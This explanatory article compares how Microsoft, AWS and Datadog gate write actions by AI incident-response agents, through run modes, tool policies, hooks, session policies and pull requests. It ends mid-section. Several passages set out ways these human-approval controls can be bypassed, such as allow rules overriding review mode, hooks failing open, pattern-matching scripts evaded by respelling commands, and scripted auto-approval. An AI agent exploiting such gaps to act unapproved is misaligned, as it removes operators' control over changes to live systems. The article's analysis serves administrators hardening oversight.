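# Approval modes in commercial AI incident-response agents, 2024 to 2026

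## What operations agents do and where approval enters

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates failures in running software and may also propose or carry out the fix. Vendors often call it an AI SRE, after the site reliability engineer, who keeps a company's online services working and responds when they fail. Sellers include cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) and monitoring companies such as Datadog, whose software collects measurements and logs from customers' systems. Most early products only diagnosed the failure and left the repair to an engineer. By late 2026, agents from all three companies could change live systems, and each company had to decide when a person must approve a change first.

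Approval matters because a repair is itself a change to a running system, and changes often cause trouble. When introducing a tool that lists recent deployments and settings changes for on-call engineers, Datadog (2024) wrote that changes trigger most incidents.

### One failure, from alert to repair

Suppose an online shop runs its checkout page as a web service in several identical copies, each with a fixed memory limit. A new release has a memory leak, which means the program holds on to data it no longer needs. Memory fills up over a few hours, the operating system kills each copy as it reaches its limit, and customers see errors.

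| Step | At the checkout service | Reads or writes |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A monitor finds too many errors and pages the engineer on call | Reads |
| Investigation | The agent examines memory graphs, logs and recent releases | Reads |
| Cause | The agent names the leak in the new release | Reads |
| Choice of remediation | The agent compares a restart, more memory and a return to the old release | Reads |
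| Application | The chosen change reaches the live service | Writes |
| Verification | The agent watches memory and errors over the next minutes | Reads |

Most of the work is in the reading steps. Tai's *Introducing Bits AI SRE, your AI on-call teammate* describes how Datadog's agent carries them out. The agent starts with the alert's message, any linked runbook (a prepared procedure for a known problem) and its own past investigations of the same alert. It then forms several hypotheses, queries the customer's data to test each one, and marks each as validated, invalidated or inconclusive. For the checkout service, the hypotheses might be a surge of shoppers, a slow database that makes requests pile up, and a memory leak. If memory use climbs steadily from the hour of the release while traffic stays flat and the database responds normally, the leak is the likely cause.

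A single cause can have several possible remedies. Restarting clears the memory and brings the page back quickly, but it leaves the leak in place and erases the data an engineer would want to inspect. Adding memory postpones the next crash and costs money. Rolling back to the old release removes the leak along with everything else in the new one, and it can fail if the new release changed the format of stored data. Whoever approves the write action therefore has to judge both the diagnosis and the remedy, because an agent can be right about one and wrong about the other. The remedy may also need to be undone. The mitigation plans that AWS's agent produces include steps to validate success and to revert the change.

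Some operations don't fit neatly into the table's division between reading and writing. Datadog's agent can post a summary to the chat program Slack or open a ticket in Jira, a task tracker, with one click. Both are writes, though neither touches the failing service. Since August 5, 2026, customers of AWS's DevOps Agent have been able to add permissions to start queries in Athena, an AWS data service, and to decrypt data, according to *What's new*, AWS's running list of changes to the agent. These operations count as reads, and neither repairs or breaks a service such as a checkout page, but queries cost money and decryption exposes content.

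### Permission, approval and scope

Three separate settings govern the one step that writes to the live service. Permission is what the agent's credentials allow it to do. Approval is whether the agent must wait for a person to approve the action. Scope is the set of actions the agent can choose from.

An agent's credentials, its menu of actions and its approval rule can each be changed separately. Suppose the checkout agent has credentials for restarts, memory increases and rollbacks, a menu of the same three actions, and a rule that the engineer on call approves each one. If a team relaxes the approval rule for restarts only, the agent restarts the service by itself, but a rollback still waits for the engineer. If the team instead withdraws only the credential for deploying releases, the agent can still propose a rollback and the engineer can still approve it, but the cloud platform blocks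 the operation. If the team removes only memory increases from the menu, the agent never proposes one, although its credentials would allow it and the engineer would have agreed.

The same separation shows up in a working product. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) gave AWS's agent permissions broad enough to open a database's firewall. The agent still could not open it, because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. A change to a network route was on the list, and it ran once Takayama pressed Approve.

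Vendors tend to describe these settings without distinguishing them. In an October 2025 update, Microsoft wrote that by default its Azure SRE Agent has "least-privilege access", which concerns permission, and never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval, which concerns approval. The same update advertises that the agent can resolve incidents autonomously by following a team's runbooks, which narrows scope and removes the wait for approval. The claims are compatible only because Microsoft presents the first two limits as defaults, which a customer can change.

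AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) is a ready-made set of permissions that AWS describes as serving "operator-approved" changes. The policy, which Takayama reproduces, allows almost every operation outside identity, credential and account management, and it contains no condition about approval. The agent's own software enforces approval instead. The policy alone therefore makes the agent look much freer than it is, but an administrator still needs it to see how far a mistaken approval could reach, because the approval rule reveals little about that.

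According to AWS's programming documentation for *ApprovalAction*, the agent pauses at a particular operation, and the approver's decision carries an identifier that ties it to that operation. For the checkout service, approving the restart would allow only the restart, and a later rollback proposal would need its own decision. In other designs, one approval covers a whole plan or a class of actions.

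### From investigating to acting, 2024 to 2026

Most AI incident-response features on general sale in 2024 produced text. PagerDuty, whose software alerts engineers on call, listed three AI features as generally available on July 30, 2024: an assistant in Slack, a feature for status updates and an "automation digest". The status feature drafted messages for different audiences, according to PagerDuty, and the digest summarised the results of automation jobs. A feature that generated runbooks was still in early access. Datadog announced the same year that its assistant, Bits AI, could investigate alerts without prompting, but offered this only in a private beta.

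AWS came closer to a write action on December 3, 2024, when it opened a preview of investigations in Amazon Q Developer, its AI assistant, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer adds operational investigation capability (Preview)* (2024). AWS's *Investigate and remediate operational issues with Amazon Q Developer (in preview)* walks through a case in which a database table has too little capacity. The assistant proposes this as a hypothesis, and the engineer accepts it. The assistant then suggests a runbook from a library of more than 400 written by AWS and thousands written by customers. The engineer fills in the parameters, previews the effect on the targeted resources, and selects Execute. The AI only suggests the runbook, and the engineer starts the change to the live system.

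The start-up Resolve AI claimed more when it launched on October 1, 2024, the date given in its blog index. It said its agent "autonomously troubleshoots and resolves production issues" and was already working in several customers' production environments. It aimed to resolve 80% of alerts and incidents without human intervention, and its launch post did not mention approval. *Introducing Resolve*, by its investor Greylock, also states that the agent "resolves" issues, but its detailed list of the agent's abilities goes only as far as suggesting remediation actions. It is unclear whether customers let the agent change their systems in 2024, or who had to agree, because no published account was found.

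*Introducing Azure SRE Agent* (dchelupati, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of May 19, 2025, presented an agent that could scale up resources, restart applications and roll back to a working version, with the user's approval. Those are the three remedies for the checkout service. Unlike the agent in Amazon's preview, Microsoft's agent carries out the operation itself once the user agrees. In *Automating devops with Azure SRE Agent*, Bisson (2025) described the product on June 5, 2025 as a "gated public preview", open only to those who signed up. He called its list of operations "sensibly small" and thought that mandatory approval might slow things down but would build trust early on. Microsoft has since made the agent generally available and lets customers choose anything from human-reviewed recommendations to fully automated responses.

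Datadog moved more slowly towards live changes. It put Bits AI SRE into limited availability at its conference on June 10, 2025, as an agent that triages alerts, suggests next steps and drafts the report after an incident (Datadog, 2025). A separate agent, then in preview, wrote code fixes. When Datadog launched Bits AI SRE on December 2, 2025, it still sold the agent as a way to find causes and the fastest path to a remediation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Datadog announced a major expansion of the Bits agents into autonomous operations at its next conference, on June 9, 2026. Datadog said in its release that Bits had until then "focused on investigating the root cause of issues". Customers govern the new actions with standing rules.

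AWS's use of the word "resolves" for AWS DevOps Agent does not establish that the agent makes repairs itself. AWS (2025) used the word for the preview on December 2, 2025, and AWS (2026) used it for general availability on March 31, 2026. In preview-period guidance on limiting the agent's access, AWS told customers to grant read-only permissions and avoid any that would let the agent modify or delete resources. The customer stories in AWS's longer launch post concern diagnosis, and neither describes the agent applying the repair. Western Governors University, an online university, cut an incident from an estimated two hours to 28 minutes because the agent found a faulty configuration. Zenchef, a restaurant software company, traced a fault to misconfigured access rights and passed the findings to the responsible engineer.

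AWS added write actions on customers' AWS resources on August 25, 2026, almost five months after the agent became generally available. Until then, customers who had bought the agent in April to "resolve" incidents could use it only to investigate them. AWS calls the new actions "directed actions" because the user must explicitly ask for each one. Those that create or modify resources are off by default.

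### Pull requests as a gate

Some repairs reach production more slowly, through a pull request, which is a code change submitted for review. Colleagues compare the proposed edit with the existing code and comment on it, and someone with the authority to do so merges it into the shared version. Tai writes that when Datadog's agent traces a failure to the code, a companion agent proposes a fix, and engineers review and merge the resulting pull request. In the checkout case, this fix would remove the leak and keep the rest of the new release. A rollback would remove the leak along with the rest of the release, while a restart or more memory would leave the leak in place.

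A pull request of this kind is a full approval gate. The agent has written to a code repository, but the live service does not change until a person merges the pull request and the company's deployment system rolls it out. However, if the repository's settings let the agent's account merge its own work, the review becomes optional.

An engineer asked to approve an operation during an outage may be alone, with errors mounting, and the operation takes effect within seconds. A pull request can usually wait until morning. Automated tests can run on it before anyone decides, the repository can require a second reviewer, and the reviewer can ask for a different fix instead of accepting or rejecting the one proposed. To open a pull request, the agent needs access to the repository but not to the production system. Pull requests are slower, however, so an engineer might approve a rollback at night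 to restore the checkout page, then merge the corrected code the next day.

Some changes could go through either gate. Many companies keep infrastructure settings in files that go through the same review as their code, and the checkout service's memory limit may be a single line in such a file. Datadog described the dilemma in 2024 for security settings. A fix made directly in the cloud console creates "drift", meaning that the live system no longer matches the files, while changing the files takes time and leaves the system exposed in the meantime. If the memory limit is raised only in the live system, the next deployment can restore the old, lower limit, and the crashes return.

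Reviewers may approve a change without examining it carefully, even when they have more time for review. In June 2026 AWS said that AI coding tools had increased the number of pull requests faster than reviewers could handle them, and that teams under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. AWS was introducing an automatic code review feature, so it had a commercial reason to stress the problem.

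## Review and autonomous modes in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent controls approval with a setting called the run mode. In review mode, the agent proposes a write action and waits for a decision, while in autonomous mode it carries out the action and reports afterwards. The agent has a "global" run mode, and each response plan and scheduled task also has its own. Response plans tell the agent which incidents to take on and how, and scheduled tasks start it at set times. The defaults differ, and other settings can override the mode, so an agent can restart production services without approval even when the team's settings page shows "Review".

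### From proposal to restart

Microsoft's *Run Modes*, as of October 26, 2026, illustrates review mode with app-service-prod, a web app on App Service, Azure's hosting service for websites. The agent reports that the app is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The user can then click Approve to start the restart or Deny to block it. In the autonomous example, the agent restarts app-service-staging, a copy for testing, and first tells the team about the repair after memory use is back to normal.

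A longer example in Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, as of June 16, 2026, shows what evidence an approver gets. At 3:47 a.m., PagerDuty raises an alert about high memory use on the prod-api service. The agent acknowledges the alert and finds that memory has climbed to 94% over two hours, with no recent deployment. It also has a record of a similar incident on January 15 that a restart resolved. It posts this evidence with its proposal to restart the service. Once someone approves, the agent restarts the service and memory falls to 42%.

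The evidence supports a restart for quick relief, but a recurring steady climb may point to a leak, as in the checkout example. Microsoft writes that the agent handles everything "while you sleep", but in review mode the problem continues until someone approves the proposed action.

An agent without write permission has to wait for a person before it can make changes, in both review and autonomous modes. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* (June 4, 2026), customers give a new agent either Reader access, which is enough for diagnosis, or Privileged access, which lets it make changes. If an agent with Reader access tries to restart an app, Azure refuses the command, and the agent asks an administrator to let it use their credentials. The administrator sees a "Grant permissions" button instead of "Approve action".

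"Grant permissions" carries more risk than "Approve action." "Approve action" lets the agent use rights it already has, while "Grant permissions" lends it the administrator's rights. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses those rights for every operation in the task, so an administrator who presses "Grant permissions" to allow one restart may also be allowing later operations.

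In either mode, the agent does not run Azure commands that delete or remove resources, or any command for Key Vault, the Azure service that stores passwords and encryption keys. It also does not change any resource that the resource's owner has locked as read-only.

### Who may approve

Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve an action or let the agent use their credentials. The table draws on Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, as of October 27, 2026.

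| Role | Approve actions | Create response plans | Create scheduled tasks | Whom Microsoft suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | No | No | No | Auditors, compliance teams |
| Standard User | No | No | Yes | First responders, engineers who diagnose |
| Author | No | Yes | No | Engineers who build custom agents and plans |
| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Managers, cloud administrators, incident commanders |

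If a company follows these suggestions, the engineer who answers an alert is a Standard User, who can ask the agent for a repair but needs an Administrator to approve it. In an example Microsoft gave in December 2025, a first-line engineer asks why an application has lost its connections, and the agent finds an invalid storage setting. When the engineer asks for a fix, the agent drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the application, and sends it to an Administrator. The Administrator approves the plan, and the agent carries out both steps. So a single approval can cover more than one operation, although Microsoft elsewhere describes review mode as requiring approval for each action.

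The Author role creates a gap in this scheme. An Author cannot approve even a single restart but can create a response plan, which includes choosing its run mode, and Microsoft appears to have published no limit on that choice. In December 2025, Microsoft listed creating response plans among the Administrator's tasks, so the person who waived approval for a class of incidents also had the authority to give it. On May 6, 2026, Microsoft still listed only three roles, and Author was not among them.

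### Which setting governs a new response plan

On October 26, 2026, Microsoft's default global mode for a new agent was Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks defaulted to Autonomous. In the document that lists these defaults, Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for incidents in test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. A team that sets up a plan for production incidents without changing the mode therefore gets Autonomous, although Microsoft recommends Review.

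Microsoft describes the agent's global mode as a fallback for plans and tasks that have no mode of their own, and a plan created in the portal normally has one. In the plan creation dialog that Microsoft described on May 28, 2026, "Autonomous (Default)" is already selected. Unless the creator changes that selection, the plan is autonomous even if the agent's global mode is Review.

A plan without a mode would fall back to the global mode, which is Review on a new agent, but Microsoft does not explain how a plan could lack one. The global mode probably also governs repairs that someone requests in an ordinary chat, since no plan or task applies there.

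On June 14, 2026, Microsoft wrote on Microsoft Learn, its main documentation site, that customers do not set run modes at the agent level. A few lines later, it described an agent-level mode that customers choose when they create the agent. The statements contradict each other if taken literally, but they are consistent if the first means only that the agent-level mode does not control plans and tasks. The October version of *Run Modes* omits the first statement and keeps the agent-level mode as a fallback.

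An autonomous plan can still act only within the agent's permissions, which produces the following results for a restart.

| Agent's access | Plan in review mode | Plan in autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Asks an Administrator for credentials | Asks an Administrator for credentials |
| Privileged | Asks an Administrator to approve | Restarts the app and reports |

According to *Execute Mitigations*, agents have Reader access by default. If a customer accepts every default, the agent will therefore still ask before a restart, because it lacks permission and not because the plan requires approval. The team may later grant write access, perhaps so that administrators no longer have to lend their credentials. The agent can then change live systems without asking under any plan left at its default setting, even though nobody has changed a run mode.

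When a customer first connects an incident platform such as PagerDuty, the agent automatically gets a "quickstart" response plan. Microsoft warned on June 23, 2026 that this plan runs alongside the customer's own plans, so the agent may process an incident twice. Microsoft does not appear to have stated which mode the quickstart plan uses. If it follows the general default, the agent could wait for approval under the customer's plan while acting on the same incident under the quickstart plan. Customers who want review for production should check or remove the quickstart plan.

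### What review mode lets through

Even in review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as write commands in Azure's command-line tool or in Kubernetes. The agent sends emails, posts to Microsoft Teams and queries outside data sources without showing these buttons, relying instead on its own reasoning and the instructions in the response plan.

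None of this changes the failing service, but it can still do harm. In the example of the checkout page, the agent might wrongly blame a slow database instead of the memory leak. Its proposal to resize the database would wait for an Administrator, who may notice the mistake. But by then the agent may already have emailed the diagnosis to half the company and sent the database team looking for a nonexistent fault. Querying an outside service can also disclose details of the incident to it.

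Microsoft offers two ways to close the gap. Tool access policies are fixed rules about the tools the agent calls. A tool is a single function, such as sending an email or running a write command. Hooks are checks that customers write and attach to points in the agent's work.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

A tool access policy matches tools by name and, for command-line tools, also by the text of the command. A sample policy in Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, as of June 16, 2026, allows read-only Kubernetes commands, requires approval for those that apply a new configuration, and denies those that delete anything.

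An administrator can set deny, allow and ask rules for the whole agent. Authors can add allow rules for a custom agent, a specialised version that the customer has built, and any user can add allow rules for a single conversation. When the agent calls a tool, the software checks for a deny rule, then an allow rule, then an ask rule. A matching deny rule blocks the call, and a matching allow rule lets it run immediately, even in review mode.

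In review mode, an ask rule on the email tool would make the agent wait for approval before sending a message. In autonomous mode, the software approves the call automatically. A rule to ask before every deployment therefore has no effect in autonomous plans and tasks, which run without asking anyone for approval, though the person who wrote it might reasonably expect it to apply everywhere.

Microsoft suggests using rules for single conversations to give an on-call engineer a temporary override, and an allow rule takes priority over an ask rule. A Standard User, who cannot press Approve, can therefore apparently write a rule that makes the approval unnecessary. The role descriptions do not mention such rules, so Microsoft may restrict them in ways it has not documented. A global deny rule would block the override, but it would also block the same operation when an Administrator wants to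 approve it.

### Hooks

A hook can run at the start of a conversation, before a tool call, after a tool call, or before the agent gives its final answer. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, as of November 9, 2026, distinguishes command hooks, which run a script, from prompt hooks, which use a language model to judge the agent's work. Hooks can account for circumstances that a name pattern misses, such as the current run mode and whether the call would change anything.

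A hook can prevent an action only if it runs before the tool call. A demonstration on Microsoft's community blog, however, used a hook that runs after the call as a "safety guardrail" to block dangerous commands. The November documentation explains that such a hook can withhold a command's result but cannot undo the command, so any files it deleted stay deleted. Microsoft's web portal supports only hooks that run after a call or before the final answer, so customers have to use the API or a configuration file to create a hook that can prevent an action.

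Hooks can also fail without anyone noticing, in several ways:

- If the script crashes or times out, the tool call goes ahead by default. Customers have to choose the stricter behaviour themselves.
- A hook for use before a tool call never runs if its author forgets to specify which tools it applies to.
- A prompt hook cannot request human approval. If the model returns a response in the format for "ask", the software treats it as a pass.
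- The agent can hand part of its work to child agents, which do not inherit hooks attached only to the parent. A child agent cannot pause for a person either, so a hook that asks for approval before a call simply blocks the command.

Microsoft also warns against treating its sample script as a security boundary. The script searches commands for dangerous patterns, and a slightly different spelling of the same command gets past it.

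Hooks can override other controls, so it matters who may create them. *Agent Hooks* restricts this to SRE Agent Administrators, but a Microsoft tutorial dated June 16, 2026, requires the Contributor role or higher. Contributor is a general Azure role that, according to *User Roles and Permissions*, carries no rights over the agent's data or conversations. The Administrator requirement is probably correct because it is more recent and appears in more places.

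### Which setting wins

The software checks hooks, then tool access policies, then the approval requirements attached to particular tools or outside connections, and finally the run mode. The following table shows how this order applies to the App Service restart, assuming the agent has write permission.

| Setting that matches the restart | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits for approval | Runs |
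| Global ask rule | Waits for approval | Runs |
| Allow rule at any level | Runs | Runs |
| Global deny rule | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hook that returns "ask" | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| Hook that returns "deny" | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hook that returns "allow", with a global deny rule | Runs | Runs |

Only a hook that returns "ask" ensures a human decision in both review and autonomous modes. A global deny rule takes precedence over any allow rule, but a hook can override it, and Microsoft logs each override. Microsoft advises customers to use tool access policies and run modes for "enforcement that has to hold". This advice makes sense as a warning about fragile scripts, but the run mode has the lowest priority of all these controls, so an allow rule can override review mode.

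Permissions are separate from this order, so no hook or rule can get around missing credentials. Microsoft has also argued for restricting an agent's environment rather than relying only on limits on the agent itself.

### Changes from July 2025 to November 2026

On July 5, 2025, Microsoft's *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)* listed three modes: read-only, review and autonomous. In read-only mode, the agent could inspect systems and give advice. The setup instructions told users to select review. The introduction stated that any action on the user's behalf required approval, which contradicted the document's own description of autonomous mode. On October 1, Jain (2025) repeated the approval requirement for write actions on Azure resources in *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent*, but only as a default.

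The product became generally available on March 10, 2026, as announced in *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026). Microsoft's documentation from March 12 still came close to the October promise. Response plans defaulted to Review and scheduled tasks to Autonomous. However, the global mode acted as a ceiling on the autonomy of any plan or task, and it also defaulted to Review. A new agent therefore could not run any plan or task autonomously until someone changed its global mode.

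Both protections disappeared within about three months. By May 10, Microsoft was describing a dialog that preselected Autonomous for new response plans. By June 14, the global mode had become a fallback. Microsoft appears to have published no explanation. It advises teams to begin with Review and switch only the triggers whose proposals they always approve, which does not fit well with making Autonomous the default for new plans. The October 2025 promise now holds for a new agent only while the agent lacks write permission.

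*Execute Mitigations* still recommended the read-only mode in June 2026 for agents that only monitor, and referred readers to *Run Modes* for the setting, but *Run Modes* lists only Review and Autonomous. Reader access is the nearest replacement, although a Reader-level agent can still make changes with an Administrator's borrowed credentials. *Agent Hooks* mentions a built-in "read-only guard" that customers cannot turn off, so some form of the old mode may remain in the software. Customers should not rely on it until Microsoft documents it again.

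At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft extended the agent to AWS and Google Cloud in a public preview. It announced no change to the two modes or their defaults, and run modes and tool approval policies also apply on both clouds. Google Cloud connections start with read access. For AWS, customers set approvals for each tool, and all AWS connections share the same settings. A company with separate AWS accounts for production and testing therefore cannot use these settings to require approval in only one of them. It would have to grant the agent different permissions in each account instead.

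Another preview puts a read-only version of the agent inside Azure Container Apps, a service for running packaged applications. This version asks for approval before it reads anything, whereas in review mode the agent reads freely and asks only before making changes.

### A scheduled task that keeps its mode

Suppose an Administrator creates a daily health check in autonomous mode. The check uses a sample prompt that Microsoft offered in May 2026, which asks for a report on apps with memory use above 80%, and the Administrator adds an instruction to restart those apps. Some weeks later, a restart interrupts a busy sales period. The team now wants a person to approve every change, so it sets the agent's global mode to Review. Microsoft describes the global mode as a choice made at creation, so customers may not be able to change it later, but this example assumes they can.

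The next morning, the task still restarts apps without asking. According to *Run Modes*, each run uses the task's configured mode, and the global mode applies only where a task has none. The new setting does prevent Standard Users from creating a task through the API with more autonomy than the global mode allows. Administrators can still do so, and Microsoft checks the limit only when someone creates a task.

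Another weak point is that Standard Users can edit scheduled tasks, which keep their mode after an update. As described, someone who isn't allowed to approve a restart could rewrite the instructions of a task that restarts apps on its own.

Under the rules of March 2026, the switch to Review would probably have worked, because the global mode then limited every task. It would have failed only if Microsoft enforced that limit only when a user chose a mode, not each time a task ran. Under the present design, a change to the global mode cannot unexpectedly leave routine tasks waiting for approval overnight, but an Administrator can no longer use that setting to stop all autonomous actions in an emergency.

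The team could also change the task's mode, but that solves the problem only for that task. A global ask rule would have no effect, because autonomous mode automatically approves the calls it flags. A global deny rule on Azure write commands would stop the restarts, but it would also stop repairs that an Administrator wants to approve. If the team withdrew the agent's write permission, the agent would have to request an Administrator's credentials for each new task that needs them.

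A command hook comes closest to what the team wants. Before each tool call, the hook receives the current run mode and a marker showing whether the call would write anything. A short script could return "ask" for every write in autonomous mode, restoring human approval for all plans and tasks at once. The team would have to install the hook at the level that also covers child agents, accept that child agents' writes will be blocked outright, and set the hook to block calls if the script fails. Without such a hook, someone has to change the mode of every response plan and scheduled task by hand.

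## Approval of each operation in AWS's agent

AWS DevOps Agent has been able to change resources in customers' AWS accounts since August 25, 2026. The operator (the person working with the agent) must approve each change before it runs. Even an approved change must be within the customer's permissions and AWS's own restrictions. Microsoft lets its customers waive approval for a whole class of incidents, but AWS documents no such setting for DevOps Agent. In December AWS announced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, and no AWS page was found that explains whether the same rules apply to it.

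### From reading to writing

Until August the agent could only read AWS resources. From May 20, however, customers could give it read and write access to GitHub, a code-hosting service, according to AWS's *What's new*. On July 23 AWS previewed a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent writes and runs its own programs during an investigation. A filter lets those programs read AWS resources but not change or delete them. Without the filter, a program with write access could carry out many operations and never stop for approval.

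From July 27, the agent displayed proposed mitigations inside an investigation, and users could refine each one before applying it. The agent still could not apply them to AWS resources itself, but AWS was already preparing for that step. It had created the permissions policy for approved changes on June 23, and it edited the policy on August 19, six days before the launch.

AWS's "directed actions" need an explicit request. An alarm can start an investigation that ends in a mitigation plan, but the agent does not carry out the plan until someone asks it to, and the operator must then approve the change. In Microsoft's review mode, the agent proposes a restart unprompted, and a person makes only one decision.

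Customers can also build custom agents that run on a schedule or, since September 14, in response to an event from a connected system. No AWS statement was found on whether these agents can request directed actions, or who would approve one if no user was present.

### How one change runs

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS explained during the preview that DevOps Agent uses one role to read the account where the customer set it up and another for each additional account. The agent needs a separate action role to make changes. The sequence below follows a description that Takayama published on August 28, 2026, which also quotes AWS's guide to directed actions.

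1. An administrator registers an action role for an AWS account. None exists by default, but AWS's console can create one.
2. The administrator turns on "agent actions" in the agent's settings.
3. An operator asks for a change, and the agent pauses to request approval for one operation.
4. The operator approves or rejects it.
5. After an approval, AWS issues temporary credentials for that operation and the resources it affects, and the agent carries it out.

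The switch in step 2 affects only accounts that have an action role, so a company with separate production and test accounts can allow changes in the test account alone. The company has no documented way to let the agent work there without approval, even though mistakes in a test system do little harm.

Some early action roles apparently did not work. On October 14, AWS published a template that creates the role with all the necessary trust settings, so that directed actions would "no longer fail at credential time". Before that, an operator with an incomplete role could approve a repair in step 4 and see it fail in step 5.

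### The four conditions

Let *o* be one operation on particular resources, such as adding a route to a given network's routing table. The agent can carry it out only if four conditions hold:

runs(*o*) ⇒ R(*o*) ∧ S(*o*) ∧ A(*o*) ∧ ¬F(*o*)

R(*o*) means that the action role allows the operation, S(*o*) that it is on AWS's list of supported actions, A(*o*) that the operator has approved it, and F(*o*) that the agent always refuses it. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The arrow points only one way because an operation can meet all four conditions and still fail, for example due to a technical error.

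AWS limits the agent to its list of supported actions and to what the operator approved through a session policy, a temporary set of permissions that comes with the credentials in step 5. The session policy covers only the approved operation and resources, and the agent can compose it only from AWS's list. The credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy allow. For example, if the role permits server restarts and route changes, and the operator approves one new route in one routing table, the agent cannot use the credentials to restart a server or change another network's routes.

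AWS therefore describes the role's permissions as a ceiling on what the agent could ever do, which is more than it can do at any one time. AWS's ready-made policy sets this ceiling very high. It allows all operations except nine excluded groups, so it will also cover most services that AWS launches in the future.

Takayama called this a rather broad grant compared with AWS's careful limits on reading. The breadth is harmless as long as the session policies work. But if a flaw let the agent obtain credentials without a proper session policy, everything the role permits would be exposed, and a narrower role would limit the damage.

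Customers can write a narrower policy themselves. AWS's preview-period guidance shows how to restrict a reading role to resources with certain names or tags, or to certain regions, and administrators can apply the same techniques to an action role. If an operator approves an operation outside the role's permissions, it fails when the agent tries to run it, so the operator may learn of the restriction only during an outage.

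The table applies the rule to several operations.

| Operation | Role allows it | On AWS's list | Operator approves | Always refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a route | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Runs |
| Add a route | Yes | Yes | No | No | Does not run |
| Add a route, with a narrower role | No | Yes | Yes | No | Fails after approval |
| Open a database's firewall | Yes | No | Makes no difference | No | Does not run |
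| Delete a database table | Yes | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Yes | Does not run |

Role and session policies govern only AWS credentials, so they cannot restrict the agent's directed actions on connected services, such as a write to a GitHub repository. Customers have to limit that access in GitHub. Since September 22, they have been able to create a private GitHub app for the agent and choose read-only or read-write access. The agent can also investigate applications in Azure and in companies' own data centres, as AWS announced in March, but an AWS role gives it no rights to repair them.

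### What approval cannot override

The agent refuses the following operations even if the role allows them and the operator approves:

- **Deleting resources**, such as servers, storage buckets, database tables or functions. AWS wants operators to do this themselves, with their own credentials.
- **Changing permissions boundaries.** A permissions boundary caps what a role can do, whatever its other permissions. Since a boundary can restrict the agent itself, AWS does not let the agent alter one.
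- **Passing a role to another service**, for example by launching a server that has its own role. Programs on that server could use the role's permissions, so the agent could indirectly gain access that it does not have itself.

For customers who use AWS's ready-made policy, the agent's refusal to delete makes the most difference. That policy excludes the identity service, so it already withholds the permissions for changing boundaries and passing roles. The agent's refusals to do those two things mainly protect customers who write a more permissive policy.

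Because the agent refuses to pass roles, it cannot make some ordinary repairs. If the checkout page is short of capacity, an engineer might launch another server, but the agent will not do this if the server needs its own role. According to Takayama's reading of the guide, the agent explains the refusal and, where possible, tells the operator how to make the change by hand.

The ban on deletion may also make some repairs harder to reverse, because undoing the creation of something usually means deleting it. Takayama's examples do not make clear whether removing a network route counts as deleting a resource. If it does, an operator who adds a route through the agent and finds that it makes the failure worse would have to remove it by hand.

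An operation can also cause an outage without deleting anything. For example, AWS's list includes route creation, and a new route can send an application's traffic to the wrong place. The session policy would limit the mistake to the approved routing table, but only the approver could prevent it.

### A test three days after launch

Takayama's two attempted repairs, one blocked and one successful, came from AWS's own demonstration of network failures. In the first scenario, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. AWS calls this kind of firewall a security group. The agent investigated and produced a mitigation plan that included the operation for adding a security-group rule. When Takayama asked for that operation in the chat, the software blocked it as unsupported. The session policy shown in AWS's console did not include the operation.

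The second scenario involved a NAT gateway, which lets servers on a private network reach the internet. This time the plan called for adding a network route, an operation on AWS's list. After Takayama approved it, the AWS console showed the new route, and the demonstration application returned to normal.

The successful repair shows that the feature worked from request to recovery in at least one account on that date, and the blocked repair shows that AWS's list can stop an operation the role permits. One example of each is not enough to tell how often customers will meet either result, or how many common repairs the list leaves out.

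The demonstration also provides little evidence of how well approval catches mistakes. Takayama was following a prepared scenario and knew what was wrong, whereas an engineer in a real outage has to judge whether the agent's diagnosis is correct. Takayama did not report rejecting a proposal, trying to exceed a session policy or requesting one of the operations that the agent always refuses. The evidence for those controls is AWS's own documentation.

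Takayama does not explain why the firewall repair was unsupported. AWS may have left it out as a precaution, since a badly written rule can expose a database to the whole internet. AWS maintains the list of supported operations, so it may have added the repair since August.

### How much one approval covers

According to AWS's guide, the credentials cover only "the specific approved operation", and Takayama reports that each write needs approval every time it runs. But in its undated programming reference for approvals, AWS lists "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as example button labels, without explaining how the two approvals differ.

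A broader approval might cover the same operation on more resources, or several operations in a plan. A(*o*) would then hold for every operation in the set, though the operator might not have considered each one. The service accepts only two decisions, approved and rejected, and treats the button's label as additional context, so it is unclear from the reference how a broader approval would work. Takayama mentions only an Approve button. Operators who see a broader option should check what it covers before choosing it.

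The same person can apparently request a change and approve it, as Takayama did. No AWS requirement for a second person was found, whereas Microsoft suggests roles that usually split the two steps between different people. With AWS's agent, the engineer on call could request and approve a repair to the checkout service alone at 3 a.m. This saves time, but the engineer would be checking a change they already wanted to make.

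The programming reference also leaves open whether the approver has to be a person. The customer's software returns the decision to the agent, and none of the documented fields proves that a human made it. A customer could perhaps write a program that approves every request, which would amount to an autonomous mode, though AWS may prevent this in a way it has not documented. AWS says its activity log, CloudTrail, attributes every approval to the approving operator, so such a program would probably appear there under the identity it used.

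### Repairs through Kiro and a pull request

AWS has also published a design in which a person approves the finished code instead of a live operation. In *Automated Incident Remediation with AWS DevOps Agent and Kiro CLI*, an undated post written after the preview, AWS connects DevOps Agent to Kiro CLI, a command-line coding agent.

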